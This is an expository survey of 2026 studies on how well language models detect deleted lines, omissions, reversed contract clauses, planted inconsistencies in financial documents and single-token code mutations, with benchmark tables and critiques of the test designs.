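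Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, which a model can copy out as one passage, while scattered deletions keep interrupting the copying. This is a bad sign for contract review, where one missing line may be the only change.

More recent models still find deletions harder to detect than insertions. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, repeated the test with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using commercial contracts, code changes and maths problems. Their insertion test was fairer because the added lines, such as invented legal clauses in the contracts, imitated the surrounding text. The models found nearly all the insertions in code but a much smaller share of the deletions. Reasoning before answering consistently helped GPT-5.2 find deletions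 in contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

Tong and colleagues were mainly interested in damaged text. Software that extracts text from scanned pages sometimes puts spaces inside words, as in "ter min ation". The models found the fewest deleted lines in contracts when a moderate share of the letters had spaces between them. They found more when every letter stood alone, but still fewer than in undamaged text. Extra spaces between whole words made little difference. A scanned contract therefore needs cleaning before a model compares it with the original. Stray spaces also produce false differences in a simple diff, but a program can remove all spaces from both texts before comparing them.

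Both studies deleted whole lines, but many edits that reverse a document's meaning delete only a word or phrase. Deleting "not" leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so a model can compare two similar sentences. That might make the deletion easier to find, but these tests don't show whether it does.

Omissions are also harder to find when the model has to work out what should be there. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys for 240 vocabulary questions after researchers either added two wrong answers or removed two right ones. Two smaller versions of Qwen2.5 caught 71% and 86% of the wrong answers but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest version restored 37.5% but also proposed more than five unsupported answers for each key that was already complete.

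### When the trusted text is a different kind of document

Sometimes the only trusted text is the document's source, such as the term sheet for a contract or the consultation transcript for a doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the medical case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They created 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of an accurate note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact, and in 202 it added or altered one. An LLM judge then read the transcript and assessed each note separately.

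The main test compared eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. The versions differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the accurate one. Ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two versions showed the same gap when run again with a Gemini model.

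In practice, a judge sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The most sensitive version flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and using software to optimise the prompt mostly changed how often the judge flagged a note, and had little effect on how well it told the two kinds of note apart.

A different procedure detected omissions better. A model first reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. It then marks each fact as present or absent in the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" On 151 pairs not used in prompt optimisation, paired discrimination for omissions was 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 in three runs of the best ordinary judge.

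Most of the gain came from requiring a separate answer for each fact. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a similar list and asked for one overall score, the judge's result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Letting the ordinary judge reason, without the list, raised its result to 0.67.

How a program combines the answers also matters. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage of listed facts that a note contains, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Similarity scores fail on long contracts for the same reason. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model grade the importance of each fact and flagging a note if any critical fact was absent. With the same answers and the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cut-off on the percentage caught 7.6%.

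They also tried a method that needs only one prompt, which tells the model to list the facts and check each one, and lets it reason before answering. The table compares the methods on the full test set.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, yes/no verdict (best version) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary judge, score (best version) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
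| Separate check of each fact, flag if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but it returned only a score, while the separate checks named the missing fact. The single prompt caught 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, and the separate checks caught 39.7%. Both methods missed most omissions overall. They did worst when the note originally stated a fact twice and the edit removed only the main statement. The separate checks caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57.

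Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from the transcripts, which could favour a method that does the same. They point out that a second fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached a similar paired score of 0.80. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate checks on all ten. However, that physician was one of the authors, and the lead author's company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

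People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients about as often as factual errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Checking for a deleted exception

The insurance clause from the previous section shows how to apply this to a contract. It reads, "The insurer must cover all drivers in the household except those under 21, unless they have passed an advanced driving test." If someone deletes everything from "unless" onwards, the remaining sentence is complete and sounds normal, but a 20-year-old who has passed the test loses cover.

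If the rest of the policy is unchanged, a diff will show the deletion immediately. If the insurer has rewritten the whole policy in plain English, a reviewer can have a model list the rules in the original and then check the new version for each one:

| Rule in the original policy | In the new policy? |
|---|---|
| The insurer must cover household drivers aged 21 or over. | Yes |
| The insurer doesn't have to cover drivers under 21 who haven't passed the test. | Yes |
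| The insurer must cover household drivers under 21 who have passed the test. | No |

The list has to give each exception its own line. If an entry read only "covers household drivers, subject to an age limit", both versions would pass. The reviewer should also look at every "No" instead of calculating the percentage of rules that were preserved.

The model should quote the words in the new policy that support each "Yes". Otherwise, it might accept a sentence elsewhere, such as "We encourage young drivers to take an advanced test", as evidence that the exception is still there. A person can quickly see that this sentence doesn't oblige the insurer to cover anyone.

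This procedure finds rules in the original that are missing from the new policy. To find added rules, such as an exclusion for flood damage, the reviewer should also list the rules in the new policy and check the original for each. Fox and colleagues tested the method only on medical notes, so their detection rates may not hold for contracts.

### Deciding what to do about a visible change

Lawyers negotiate contracts by exchanging drafts with visible edits, called redlines, so the reviewer only has to decide whether to accept the changes, not find them. The law firm Crosby and the AI training-data company micro1 tested models on this task with RedlineBench, which simulates negotiations over software contracts between a small supplier and larger customers. Lawyers played both sides and wrote criteria for a good response at each stage. A panel of three LLM judges decided whether each model's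 redlines met the criteria.

The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which now have newer versions. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria, depending on the model and stage, when the lawyers thought the other side's edit was acceptable, but only 6% to 50% when the lawyers thought it should be rejected. The gap was widest in a scenario where the supplier's side was told it had to win the deal, but it was also large in the two scenarios without that instruction.

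Crosby and micro1 attribute this to a bias towards agreement. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that a model can meet an "accept" criterion by leaving an edit alone but has to notice a problem and act on it to meet a "reject" criterion. The number of edits fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap and made 10.8 edits per task, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap and made 27.0. The lawyers made 29.5.

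The benchmark measures commercial judgment as well as comprehension, so a model could understand that an edit turns "must" into "may" and still recommend accepting it. A lawyer shouldn't assume a redline is acceptable just because a model didn't flag it. It would be safer to have the model state, for each change, what the client could demand before and what the client can demand now, and leave the decision to a person.

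The models' edits can also make later comparisons harder. The lawyers' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Between 62% and 81% of the models' edits affected at least 30% of a paragraph, compared with 51% of the lawyers'. When a model replaces a whole paragraph to change one term, the diff can show a large block of old text and another of new text, which makes it much harder to see that a "must" became "may". When using a model to redline a contract, it helps to tell it to change as few words as possible.

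## Can a model find a reversed clause when it has only the altered document?

Without the original, a person or model can find a reversed clause only if the edit conflicts with another passage, with outside law or fact, or with the way people normally draft such documents. Recent models find many conflicts between passages. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 76% of the conflicts that experts had planted in long documents. But models also report many conflicts that aren't real, often because they overlook an exception.

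### When an edit leaves evidence

An invented supply contract shows the difference. Clause 4 gives the customer 30 days to pay each invoice, and clause 12 charges interest on any invoice still unpaid after 30 days. Clause 7 reads, "If the supplier cancels the order, it must repay the deposit." No other clause mentions the deposit.

If someone changes "30 days" to "90 days" in clause 4 of a contract, a careful reader can notice that customers will owe interest under clause 12 while they still have two months to pay. If someone instead changes "must" to "may" in clause 7, the supplier can cancel the order and keep the customer's money, and nothing else in the contract conflicts with this.

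A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem with clause 7. Two contracts could have identical text even though the parties to one agreed on "must" and somebody changed it to "may", while the parties to the other agreed on "may" from the start. A reviewer who sees only the text can't tell them apart and will flag the unaltered contract as often as the altered one, so recall equals the false-alarm rate for such pairs.

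Knowing how contracts are normally drafted helps a little, because optional refunds are unusual. Suppose 2% of unaltered supply contracts contain one, and someone makes this edit in 100 contracts out of 100,000. About 2,000 unaltered contracts would have the same wording, so a reviewer who reported every optional refund as tampering would be right about one time in 21. A lawyer acting for the customer would still want to know about the term, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. Asking a model for terms that are unusually bad for the client can therefore catch some edits that a search for contradictions can't.

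Someone who deliberately alters clause 4 of a contract can also change clause 12 to match, which removes the conflict. Studies rarely test such edits. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tested people on forged bank statements and tax forms, but the forgeries contained mismatched identifiers known to the researchers, and the study did not cover document sets that agreed throughout. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records AI agents leave of their work, found that readers could often use a record to identify a fault but did not notice where the record differed from what had happened.

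Changing "must" to "may" can be hard to catch even when another clause still states the duty. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, define a contradiction as two clauses that cover the same situation and that no single course of action can satisfy. Suppose a schedule to the supply contract still requires the supplier to repay the deposit. A supplier who repays it complies with both the schedule and the altered clause 7, so the two don't contradict each other under this definition, even though only the schedule entitles the customer to demand the money. A prompt for contract review should therefore ask the model whether two clauses give each party the same rights, as well as whether someone could obey both.

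Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition of inconsistency in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*. They count a policy as inconsistent if it requires certification for all frontline staff but makes participation voluntary for some employees. Their models were told that a conflict was present and only had to name its type, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find one.

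### Contracts with planted flaws

The CLAUSE benchmark by Roy Choudhury and colleagues is the most direct test on contracts. It has just over 7,500 altered contracts from two public collections, CUAD (commercial agreements) and ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements). The alterations introduce five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistency. Each kind has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, making ten categories in total.

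The models had three tasks: say whether a contract contained any discrepancy, identify which of the two kinds of conflict it contained, and find and explain the flawed passages. The table shows results from the yes-or-no task for CUAD contracts in which the planted flaw was an ambiguity that conflicted with the law. The third column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

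| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Clean contracts flagged (calculated) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6% | about 82% | 32.9% | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.4% | about 88% | 40.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | about 74% | 51.2% | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | about 95% | 48.1% | 63.7 |
| Always answering "altered" | 100% | 100% | about 50% | about 66 |

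Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because of its F1, but always answering "altered" would have given a slightly higher F1. The same is true of the other nine categories on CUAD, where the model's F1 ranged from 62.8 to 65.4 and its accuracy from 47.1% to 49.8%.

Three of the four models flagged clean contracts more often than altered ones. A model that couldn't detect the flaws at all would flag both at about the same rate, so something else about the files or prompts probably influenced the answers.

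According to the description of the procedure, models received "both the original and perturbed documents" for this task. This more likely means that the test set contained both kinds of contract, because the formal definition refers to one document at a time and the scores imply that about half the contracts were unaltered. It could also mean that each prompt contained two versions to compare, which would make it a different and much easier task.

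F1 is also misleading for comparing the two collections. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that ContractNLI is harder, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on inconsistencies with the law was 63.8 on CUAD but 51.9 on ContractNLI. But the published figures imply that only about a third of the ContractNLI items in that category had planted flaws, compared with half of the CUAD items. Because of that difference, always answering "altered" would score about 66 on CUAD and about 50 on ContractNLI, so the lower F1 isn't evidence that the model is worse at finding flaws in ContractNLI.

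When asked to name the kind of conflict, the models were given only altered contracts, so "no contradiction" was never correct. Accuracy on CUAD ranged from 47% to 64%. Always naming the same kind of conflict would be right roughly half the time. On ContractNLI, the highest accuracy was 73%.

When the models were asked to find and explain the flaws, LLM judges gave most explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Adding one worked example to the prompt helped the models find more of the planted flaws, but they also reported more flaws that nobody had planted.

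CLAUSE has other limits as a test of reversing edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the flaws, and a Gemini model screened them. Three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the edits and accepted 98.6% of those. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the paper does not report that lawyers checked individual edits. Altered contracts contained about three or four flaws on average, so a reviewer had several chances to notice that something was wrong. All four models are now old.

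### Contradictions in long financial documents

Another problem with asking a yes-or-no question about a long contract is that the supposedly clean version may contain real mistakes. Kensho, an AI company owned by the financial-data firm S&P Global, gives evidence of this in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). The evidence comes from FIND, a set of 500 documents that includes company filings, bond disclosures, government reports and non-fiction books. Half the documents are longer than about 60 pages. Financial experts edited each one to plant inconsistencies, such as a total that no longer matched its table or a reference to the wrong figure.

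The models had to list every inconsistency they could find. The table shows the share of planted ones that each model found.

| Type of document | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| S&P reports on planned bond sales | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Company quarterly reports | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Bond disclosures | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
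| Non-fiction books | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Average | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

The models did worse on longer documents, on evidence near the end, and on structural errors such as wrong page references. GPT-5.5 was the newest model tested, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that the experts hadn't planted. Financial experts reviewed a sample of these from the original documents and judged more than half to be real, and about two thirds to be either real or close enough to be worth pointing out. On average, the model found about one previously unnoticed inconsistency per financial document and three per research paper. Some of the "clean" contracts in CLAUSE may likewise contain discrepancies, in which case a model that answered "yes" was right but was marked wrong.

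The experts set out to create conflicts, so every planted item left evidence in the document, like the edit to clause 4. The edit to clause 7 leaves no such evidence, so the 76% figure can't be taken as the share of all reversed clauses that GPT-5.5 would find. Finding a conflict also doesn't show which passage is wrong. If clause 4 gives 90 days and clause 12 gives 30, somebody could have altered either one. Kensho notes that choosing the right correction requires information from outside the document.

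A small test on contracts also suggests that length matters. In *ContraVis*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. Given only the contract text, a model found three in each of the 15- and 31-page contracts, but only one in each of the 47- and 55-page contracts. The researchers then gave the model each paragraph together with the paragraphs it referred to and others on similar subjects. This time the model found three or four contradictions in every contract, but its total false alarms rose from 6 to 13. With only 20 planted contradictions, the exact rates are very uncertain.

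### Why other tests give lower scores

GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies in FIND but 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). Since the model is the same, the gap must come mainly from differences between the tests.

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. They then discarded an error if the model that planted it judged it too easy or could find it. This left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. The remaining errors are unusually hard, so scores on the final test are weak evidence of how often a model would find an ordinary one. On that test, GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini had planted and 30.9% of its own.

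Success also depended on the number of guesses. Models could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and succeeded if any of them contained the error. GPT-5's success rate was 39.1% with ten guesses, 19.2% with three and 9.0% with one. A lawyer who checked only GPT-5's top three passages would miss about half of the errors in its full list.

The planted errors in FLAWS are also closer to careful sabotage. The model that planted an error could change several passages to keep the paper coherent, much as someone might change clause 12 to match clause 4. There may then be no two passages that disagree, so the reviewer has to notice that the science is wrong. Xi and colleagues required each error to be detectable from the text, so even this test leaves out edits that give no evidence.

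*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The best model, GPT-4o, which is now old, had an F1 of 48.3 overall and 38.0 on reasoning errors, the category that includes contradictory clauses. Models got credit only if they quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error, so a model that found a contradiction but mislabeled it got none.

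The human reviewers had an F1 of 57.9 on reasoning errors, but GPT-4o actually found more of them:

| Reviewer | Reasoning errors found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 28.4% |
| Human reviewers | 44.0% | 84.6% |

The people did better overall because they raised far fewer false alarms. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, since it generated the errors and helped filter them.

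In this test, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3 14B's F1 on reasoning errors from 16.6 to 29.1. This compares the same model with and without reasoning, so it is better evidence of reasoning's effect than a comparison between models. F1 fell from about 40 to 17 as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words.

### False alarms from overlooked exceptions

In a contract, two clauses can seem to conflict when one is an exception to the other. In the earlier insurance example, the words "Subject to clause 9" reconcile the cover for household drivers with the drink-driving exclusion. If such words are in a neighbouring sentence, a model that compares only the two clauses will probably miss them and report a contradiction.

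Sami and colleagues measured how much the surrounding text helps. They wrote clauses that conflicted with existing ones and inserted them into the staff policies of a local government and a university. The local government's policies contained about 1,750 clauses, which gives over 1.5 million possible pairs, so a program first had to select pairs worth checking.

The program used embeddings to help select pairs of clauses to compare. Embeddings score opposite clauses as similar, which makes them bad at detecting reversals but useful for finding candidate pairs, since a clause and its opposite are usually on the same topic. For each clause, a model also wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict it, and the program favoured real clauses that resembled the imaginary one. A language model then judged each selected pair.

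When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions in the local government's policies and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the five clauses before and after each one, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. On the university's policies, adding the surrounding clauses cut false alarms from 29 to 6, and the model found 43 of 50 contradictions either way. These counts leave out some unplanned matches involving an inserted clause, so the number of reports to check would be higher.

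More context can also lead a model to explain away a real conflict. When GPT-5.1 rejected a contradiction, it had usually decided that the two clauses governed different situations. Letting the model search for more text made the results worse, with F1 on the local government's policies falling from 0.84 to 0.69. Sami and colleagues suggest that the extra passages gave the model irrelevant reasons to dismiss a conflict.

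Asking a model to find contradictions in a whole document at once produced far more false alarms than checking pairs separately. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions within single documents, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. The pairwise method also found five real contradictions in public documents, three in the university's regulations and two in US federal personnel policies.

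The test by Sami and colleagues is easier than finding sabotage in one respect, because they added a conflicting clause and left the original in place, so the document always contained both sides of the contradiction. Someone who edits a clause replaces the original, and a conflict remains only if another passage depends on the old wording.

A newer model had the same trouble with exceptions. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, to search for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and, like a contract, consists largely of rules, permissions and exceptions. Two people checked every reported conflict.

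| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Agent with access to the whole document | 9 | 0 |
| One section at a time, with proof required | 10 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no proof required | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, with proof required | 13 | 5 |

Many of the false reports occurred because the model missed a nearby exception. In one, the model reported a conflict between a permission to transform text and bans on certain content, although the passage granting the permission said that the permission still applied in such cases.

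The most successful method let the model report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explained why no response could satisfy both, and explained why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the problem. In one confirmed conflict, a user supplies broken code and asks the model only to add comments. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the code alone, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

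Nobody planted conflicts in the Model Spec, so there is no way to tell from the study what share of the real ones the method found. Precision was low partly because a published and regularly revised document probably contains few conflicts. GPT-5's unplanned reports in FIND were right more often, probably because checking a total against its table is simpler than judging whether two rules conflict, which depends on their scope and exceptions. Contracts contain both figures and rules, so a model may be more reliable on a contract's figures than on its duties.

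The same three requirements could reduce false alarms in contract review. In the supply contract, a model would have to describe a customer who pays on day 60, explain that clause 4 allows this but clause 12 charges interest for it, and confirm that no other clause reconciles the two. A person could check that argument in a minute or two.

### Conflicts with outside sources

Some edits conflict with the law but not with the rest of the document. If a statute required suppliers to return deposits, a reviewer who knew the statute could question the altered clause 7. When the models in CLAUSE had to identify the relevant law from memory, even the best cited the right one in less than 14% of cases.

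Reference material can help a model, but an incomplete reference can make it less likely to notice errors. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer standards often replace. The models had to check answers that cited a standard, sometimes an outdated one. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, but no statement that one replaced the other.

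In some runs, the models also received an official-looking record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had removed half the replacements from this record, so in those cases it wrongly listed the old standard as current. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught.

| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
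| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models could usually work out the replacement from the texts, but they often relied on the record instead. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

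The study concerns outdated citations, not altered clauses, but a contract reviewer could face the same problem if its legal database lacks a recent amendment. It would be safer to supply the text of the relevant statutes, tell the model that the collection may be incomplete, and have it quote the provision that each suspicious clause appears to break.

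## Can models catch a one-token change in code?

The best recent models catch most small faults in short programs, and most known bugs in real code changes when shown what changed. They do much worse when shown only one version of a function and asked whether it is secure, and often give the same answer for the faulty and repaired versions. But a reviewer who suspects a reversal in code can run the program to check what it does, which isn't possible with a contract.

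### One word in an access check

Suppose a payroll system decides whom to admit with the line `return has_password and is_staff`, and somebody changes "and" to "or".

| Visitor | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member with the password | Admitted | Admitted |
| Staff member without the password | Refused | Admitted |
| Outsider with the password | Refused | Admitted |
| Outsider without the password | Refused | Refused |

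The edit changes the outcome for two of the four kinds of visitor. If the programmer wrote only two tests, one with a staff member who has the password and one with an outsider who doesn't, both would still pass after the edit, even though each runs the altered line. A third test, in which an outsider enters a stolen password, would pass with "and" and fail with "or".

Software engineers make edits like this on purpose to find gaps in their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to a program and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If no test fails, the tests don't detect the change. Researchers also use this technique to test language models, since a tool can produce thousands of mutants with little effort.

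### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Some mutants, called "equivalent mutants", behave exactly like the original. If a program stores ages as whole numbers, changing `age >= 18` to `age > 17` has no effect. If it also accepts fractions, the same edit admits someone aged 17.5. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software development, and that no procedure can identify all of them.

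Equivalent mutants, which change a program's text but not its behaviour, are a nuisance for engineers, but they make it possible to measure false alarms. A reviewer who reports that one changes the program's behaviour is wrong. A test on contracts could use harmless rewording in the same way, but lawyers could argue about whether a reworded clause means the same thing.

Shu and colleagues gave models pairs of Java or C functions, an original and its mutant, and asked whether the two always produce the same output for the same input. The rates in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

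| Model | Language | Real changes recognised | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | Java | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-4, prompted | C | 98% | 95% |
| UniXCoder, trained for the task | Java | 99% | 36% |
| CodeT5+, trained for the task | C | 88% | 3% |

GPT-4 recognised nearly all the real changes, but only because it called almost every pair different. It is a 2023 model, and the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so its result is weak evidence about current models that can reason first. The trained models did much better, including UniXCoder, which has only 110 million parameters. But their training and test pairs came from the same 37 programs, so they might do worse on unfamiliar code.

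The researchers also sorted 129 mistakes by their LLM-based methods into six types:

| What the model got wrong | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of `++` and `--` | 37 | `--x` lowers *x* before the program uses it |
| Comparisons that partly overlap | 33 | `>=` becomes `==` |
| Limits set earlier in the function | 32 | An earlier line already rules out negative values |
| Algebra | 19 | Two different formulas always give the same result |
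| Opposite comparisons | 4 | `>=` becomes `<` |
| Mirrored comparisons | 4 | `>=` becomes `<=` |

Only eight mistakes involved a comparison changed to its opposite or mirror image. This is mildly encouraging for detecting reversals, but the counts also depend on how many edits of each type the test contained. The third type most resembles the problem with contracts, where a clause's meaning can depend on a definition twenty pages earlier.

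### Describing what the code seems meant to do

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's description of a program changes when the program does. GPT-4 explained the original program and an altered version, called a mutant, in plain English in separate sessions. Two of the researchers then compared the explanations and counted a success if they could tell from them what had changed.

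The first experiment tested 324 mutations, 27 in each of 12 Python programs. GPT-4 succeeded on 76.5% of the mutations in programs with a single function, 33.3% in programs with a single class (a bundle of related functions and data), 28.4% in programs with several classes, and 17.3% in multi-threaded programs, which run several tasks at once. The more complex programs were probably also longer (the median length was 60 lines for successes and 116 for failures), so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of complexity and length. The position of the mutation made no significant difference.

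GPT-4 failed in many cases because it described what the code seemed meant to do. One function, `get_min`, returned the first item in a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item first. After a mutation made it return the last item, GPT-4 still wrote that it "returns the smallest element in the heap". In another program, a mutation made a function print the contents of customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances, but the label "Wallet:" remained. GPT-4 still described wallet balances. It also missed a deleted step in merge sort, a standard sorting method that must have appeared many times in its training data. Models predicting hidden contract clauses similarly favoured the usual terms.

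Khatib and colleagues also count some less worrying cases as failures, in which both explanations were accurate but too general to mention the altered detail. A short explanation has to leave out more of a long program, so the 17.3% reflects how much detail GPT-4 included as well as how well it read the code.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 explained the same 50 programs written by people, with three mutations of each:

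| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement deleted, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Arithmetic or logical operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The middle row, which includes edits like changing "and" to "or", shows the largest improvement. In more than 48% of its successes, GPT-5.2 also described the altered code as a mistake, without being asked to look for mistakes. The study does not report how often it called correct code mistaken, so the 85.3% can't be compared with a false-alarm rate. Most of these programs were single functions, and the researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on the multi-threaded programs where GPT-4 did worst.

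Asking a model to trace particular values through the code might avoid some of these failures, because it is then less able to rely on what the code is probably for. For the payroll system, "What does this line return for an outsider with the password?" is a better question than "What does this line do?" In a preliminary experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), the model deepseek-chat correctly predicted the output of Python programs 88% to 89% of the time when it answered at once, and 98% to 100% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Liu and Gao also checked 337 of its statements about the structure of the code and found no errors. The programs were short, though, and nobody had tampered with them.

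### Reviewing a change to a program

Programmers normally review each other's work as a diff, which shows the old line and the new one. This is like checking a contract against a trusted original.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 diffs. For 100 of them, a program planted bugs in short pieces of code. It used 13 kinds of mutation, including wrong comparison operators, off-by-one counts and deleted security checks. The other 50 came from real bug fixes in well-known open-source projects. The median length was 5 lines for the artificial diffs and 117 for the real ones. The table gives F1 scores.

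| Model | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Across all 150 diffs, Haiku found 29.3% of the bugs, and 48.6% of its reports were correct. Sonnet found fewer bugs, 24.8%, but 55.8% of its reports were correct. All five models found about 70% of the security bugs but only 13% to 25% of the logic bugs. Every diff contained at least one supposed bug, so the study can't measure how often a model would report a bug in a diff that has none.

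Kumar and colleagues conclude that artificial tests overstate ability by an order of magnitude. The gap is probably much smaller, because the labels on the real changes are doubtful. A program labeled as bugs the lines that each bug fix removed or altered, and no person checked the labels. There is also nothing in the description of the data to indicate that anyone reversed the fixes before giving them to the models. If the models were given the fixes as merged, they were being tested on changes that removed the bugs, and a model that reported no bug may have been correct.

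The same paper has better evidence from Haiku and Sonnet's reviews of 50 real changes in another benchmark, for which people had selected 136 correct comments. Haiku's F1 there was 0.364 and Sonnet's was 0.271, far below the scores for artificial changes but more than five times the scores on the first set of real ones. Kumar and colleagues also blame the size of real diffs, but nearly all the small diffs in their data were artificial and all the large ones were real, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of using real changes. The work was part of a project that sells automated code review.

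In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a more careful test. They traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change became part of the shared code, and people discovered the others later. A model working as an agent received the change, could search the project and run code, and listed its comments in order of importance. Nobody told it there was a bug. The table shows how often one of its top five comments identified the known bug.

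| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Averaged over the two groups, the best result rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which may do better. The bugs in the second column got past the original human reviewers.

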